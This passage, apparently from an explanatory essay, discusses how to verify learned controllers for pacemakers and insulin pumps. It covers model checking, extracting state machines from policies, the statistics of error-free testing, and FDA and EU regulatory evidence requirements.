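The model checker also showed that mode switching might never start when it was needed. The algorithm counts atrial intervals shorter than 350 ms as fast. In one check, the atria beat every 100 to 200 ms, but the device ignored some beats because they fell inside a blanking period. Two 200 ms intervals then looked like one 400 ms interval, which the algorithm counted as slow. If this happened often enough, the device kept following the atria indefinitely.

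### How many rules somebody has to write

Engineers can check a policy against the two rate limits even if it learned from labelled traces. Somebody still has to write the limits, but writing two short rules takes far less work than translating the 33 sentences of the dual-chamber requirements. Supporters of learned rewards could therefore argue that their approach still avoids most of the translation.

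Endless loop tachycardia is a problem for this argument. A ventricular beat sometimes travels backwards and makes the atria beat. The pacemaker senses the atrial beat and paces the ventricle after the AV delay, and the paced beat travels backwards too. The loop can keep a healthy heart beating at the upper rate limit, although every pulse obeys both limits. Jiang and colleagues had to write another requirement describing this pattern to find the loop. A team that verifies only the two limits has to rely on the learned reward to discourage every other harmful pattern.

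A separately written rule can catch errors in the reward that would go unnoticed if the reward were also the standard for verification. If engineers forget to account for natural heartbeats in a rule and use that rule both to train the policy and to verify it, the policy passes despite the omission. A classifier trained on cardiologists' labels probably has different faults from a rule written by engineers, so each can expose errors in the other.

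### The heart in the model

At first, the model checker found no endless loop, because the heart model had no backward conduction. The loop appeared once Jiang and colleagues added conduction in both directions. They then made the device ignore atrial signals for 500 ms after eight repetitions of the pattern, and the model checker confirmed that the loop could no longer continue forever. In *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues call the patient model the biggest challenge, because it has to be detailed enough to express medical requirements and general enough to cover every input.

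A heart model that allows any rhythm includes some that no patient has. In *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers*, Chen, Diciolla and colleagues combined the same pacemaker model with a more realistic heart model based on patient recordings. In a one-minute test with a slow heart, the pacemaker raised the number of beats from 43 to 69. It did not pace a normal heart.

They also let the heart switch between normal, slow and fast rhythms every 30 seconds, and calculated the probability that every minute would contain 60 to 100 beats. Over three of these periods, the probability was 0.324 without the pacemaker and 0.632 with it. The second figure looks alarming for a medical device, but both follow from the assumed heart. It started in a normal rhythm with probability 0.4 and in a slow or fast one with probability 0.3 each. At each switch, the next rhythm was normal with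 probability 0.9 and slow or fast with probability 0.05 each:

- Always normal: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324
- Never fast: 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.632

The pacemaker corrected every slow period and none of the fast ones, as it should, since pacing cannot slow a heart. The requirement was imperfect because a heart with regular 20-second pauses can satisfy it.

The computing time rises quickly with the number of periods. Three periods have 3³ = 27 possible sequences of rhythms, and the program took 27 seconds. Nine periods, or four and a half minutes of heartbeats, have 19,683 sequences, and the program took almost 17 hours on a computer of the time.

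A proof about a model protects a patient only if the program in the device behaves like the model. In *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN*, Sharma (2013) wrote 18 formulas for pacemaker requirements, checked a model against them, and used 16 translation rules to turn the model into C code. Sharma argues that the rules preserve the properties already proved. A team with a neural policy would have to show that the network on the device's chip chooses the same actions as the one the team verified.

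### Extracting a state machine from a policy

If engineers can describe a trained policy as a small automaton, they can use it in a model checker in place of the hand-written timers. Komp and colleagues came close to this when they extracted the same 20-state machine from all eight controllers, but they did not run it through a model checker. For safety guarantees, they refer readers to shields and to the work of Jiang and colleagues.

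That machine covers only the states that came up in the runs. Eight bits allow just 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so an engineer could run the network on each one and record its action, without simulating a heart. The resulting table would describe the controller completely if the controller has no memory of its own and always takes its most probable action. A model checker could then determine which of the 236 remaining inputs can occur and whether the actions there are safe.

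Nobody can make such a table for a policy with continuous inputs. The insulin policy of Fox and colleagues received 48 glucose readings and 48 doses. If each reading is a whole number from 40 to 400 mg/dL, the readings alone have more than 10¹²² combinations. Sorting each reading into one of ten ranges still leaves 10⁴⁸, and the policy might give different doses for two readings in the same range. A machine extracted this way only approximates the policy, so a proof about the machine might not hold for the policy. Engineers could install the extracted machine instead of the network so that the proof applies to the device, but the machine might control glucose less well.

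Devices that adapt to the patient are also difficult to check exactly. In *Closed-loop quantitative verification of rate-adaptive pacemakers*, Paoletti, Patanè and Kwiatkowska (2017) studied a pacemaker that uses a motion sensor and an electrical measurement of the heart to speed up its pacing during exercise. No exact model-checking method exists for their model, which combines continuous quantities with random delays, so they estimated how often a requirement holds from a sample of simulated runs.

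### What zero errors shows

A sample without errors still leaves room for a high error rate. Suppose errors occur independently at an average rate of λ an hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Komp and colleagues found no errors in a test they put at about 2.75 hours of operation, so the upper limit is 3 ÷ 2.75 = 1.1 errors an hour, or 26 a day. If the test lasted 3 hours and 20 minutes, as a 40 ms time step implies, the limit is still about 22 a day. The true rate may well be zero, but a test of this length cannot establish that.

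The limit on the error rate is weaker for any one kind of patient because each heart setting took up a sixth of the test, or about 27 minutes. For patients with complete heart block, who depend on the device for nearly every beat, the limit is 6.5 errors an hour.

Errors may also come in clusters. If a controller fails only during a rare rhythm that lasts ten minutes, it may make hundreds of errors in one episode and none for months. The number of such episodes in the test then matters more than the number of hours.

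An implanted pacemaker has to work for years. The acceptable number of errors depends on their effects. A single missed beat usually does no harm, but one badly timed pulse sent the woman with the defibrillator into ventricular fibrillation. The table gives the error-free test time needed for each of three possible targets.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free operation needed |
|---|---|
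| One a day | 3 days |
| One in ten years of use | 30 years |
| One a year among 1,000 patients | 3,000 years |

At 40 ms per step, a 30-year test would be about 80,000 times as long as Komp and colleagues' test and would take about 24 billion steps, 24 times as many as their longest training run. Fox and colleagues simulated about 240 years of insulin treatment in total, so a 30-year test is realistic in simulation and a 3,000-year test is possible with enough computers. No hospital could run either test before approving a device.

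One error during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. If engineers retrain the controller to remove the error, the test has to start again, because the earlier hours were run on a different controller.

Longer simulations also cannot correct a mistake in the simulator. A controller could pass 3,000 simulated years on a heart without backward conduction, then start an endless loop in a patient whose heart has it. For a controller with eight input bits, the complete table of 256 actions would be better evidence than any number of error-free hours, because the same bits always produce the same action. Engineers testing an insulin policy with 96 inputs have to rely much more on simulated hours and on written limits outside the policy.

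### What regulators ask about

The US FDA comes closest to asking about training objectives in its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the agency asks for a description of the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, and of the loss functions that developers used to design and optimise it.

The loss function, which a training algorithm minimises, does not necessarily reveal the reward. In a basic policy gradient method, the loss multiplies the negative log-probability of each action by the return that followed. This formula is the same whether the return penalises low glucose or ignores it. A manufacturer could therefore describe the loss accurately without telling the regulator what the policy was rewarded for. Reviewers would need the reward function itself and, if it was learned, the labelled examples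 and the instructions given to labellers.

The FDA's draft guidance is still not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months. Even final guidance only describes the agency's current thinking and does not legally bind manufacturers.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), sets out a separate route for devices that change after approval. The law firm Knobbe Martens describes a predetermined change control plan as a document that states which changes a manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. According to the consultancy WCG, the manufacturer needs no new submission for changes consistent with the authorised plan.

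A plan for a pump that retrains its policy every month could keep the reward fixed, limit how far any dose may change, and require each new policy to pass the same simulated emergencies. The reward needs to stay fixed because a small change in its weight on low glucose could alter every dose. A plan that let a learned reward update from patients' feedback would be much harder to assess, because the standard for good treatment would change along with the treatment.

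The FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. A small pacing network would not normally count as generative AI, but the paper's approach to risk could still apply to it. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes that approach as combining how independently a device acts with how serious a wrong output would be. An unsupervised pacemaker would rank high on both, while an insulin system whose doses a physician approves would rank lower on independence. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments and that commenters disagree about the best approach.

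The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in medical devices that need outside assessment as high-risk, and the technical documentation it requires for high-risk systems includes what the system is designed to optimise for. The reward function is the most exact description of this, but a manufacturer might instead give a phrase such as "time in the healthy glucose range", which doesn't show how the system trades off high against low glucose. The European Commission has since proposed loosening the Act's requirements for medical devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation normally requires a clinical investigation for implants such as pacemakers, with exceptions for some modified versions of existing devices.

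### Whether patients benefit

A device can be authorised without anyone having measured its effect on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They followed links from the agency's summaries to a public register of trials, then searched for published results.

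| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred main outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

Three of the 34 trials measured patient-centred outcomes, which included death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. Another 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit, and the remaining three measured processes such as the speed of work. The search could have missed trials that the FDA's summaries did not link to, so the count of three trials with patient-centred outcomes is a minimum. Abulibdeh and colleagues also note that the agency has monitoring data that it does not publish.

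Most AI-enabled medical devices reached the market by showing that they were "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this route does not require tests on people before sale. The earlier *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found randomised trials for only 6 of 691 devices.

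We can learn little about pacemakers from these figures. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 devices, and a program that marks a shadow on a scan leaves the decision to a doctor. All 691 devices in the earlier count were in the FDA's middle risk class, while pacemakers are in the highest, for which the agency demands more evidence. The figures do show that a manufacturer can get an AI device authorised without public evidence that it improves health, so a team cannot treat authorisation as proof that its reward function led to better care.

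Even a randomised trial can leave the reward largely untested. Abulibdeh and colleagues count a physiological measurement as indirect evidence unless the trial links it to a clinical outcome. The main outcome of the randomised insulin trial in China, the share of time in the target glucose range, is indirect by that standard. The system's reward very probably tracked the same quantity, so the trial mostly showed that the policy achieved what it was trained to achieve. Finding out whether the reward left out something important to patients would take a longer trial that measured outcomes such as complications, hospital stays and quality of life.
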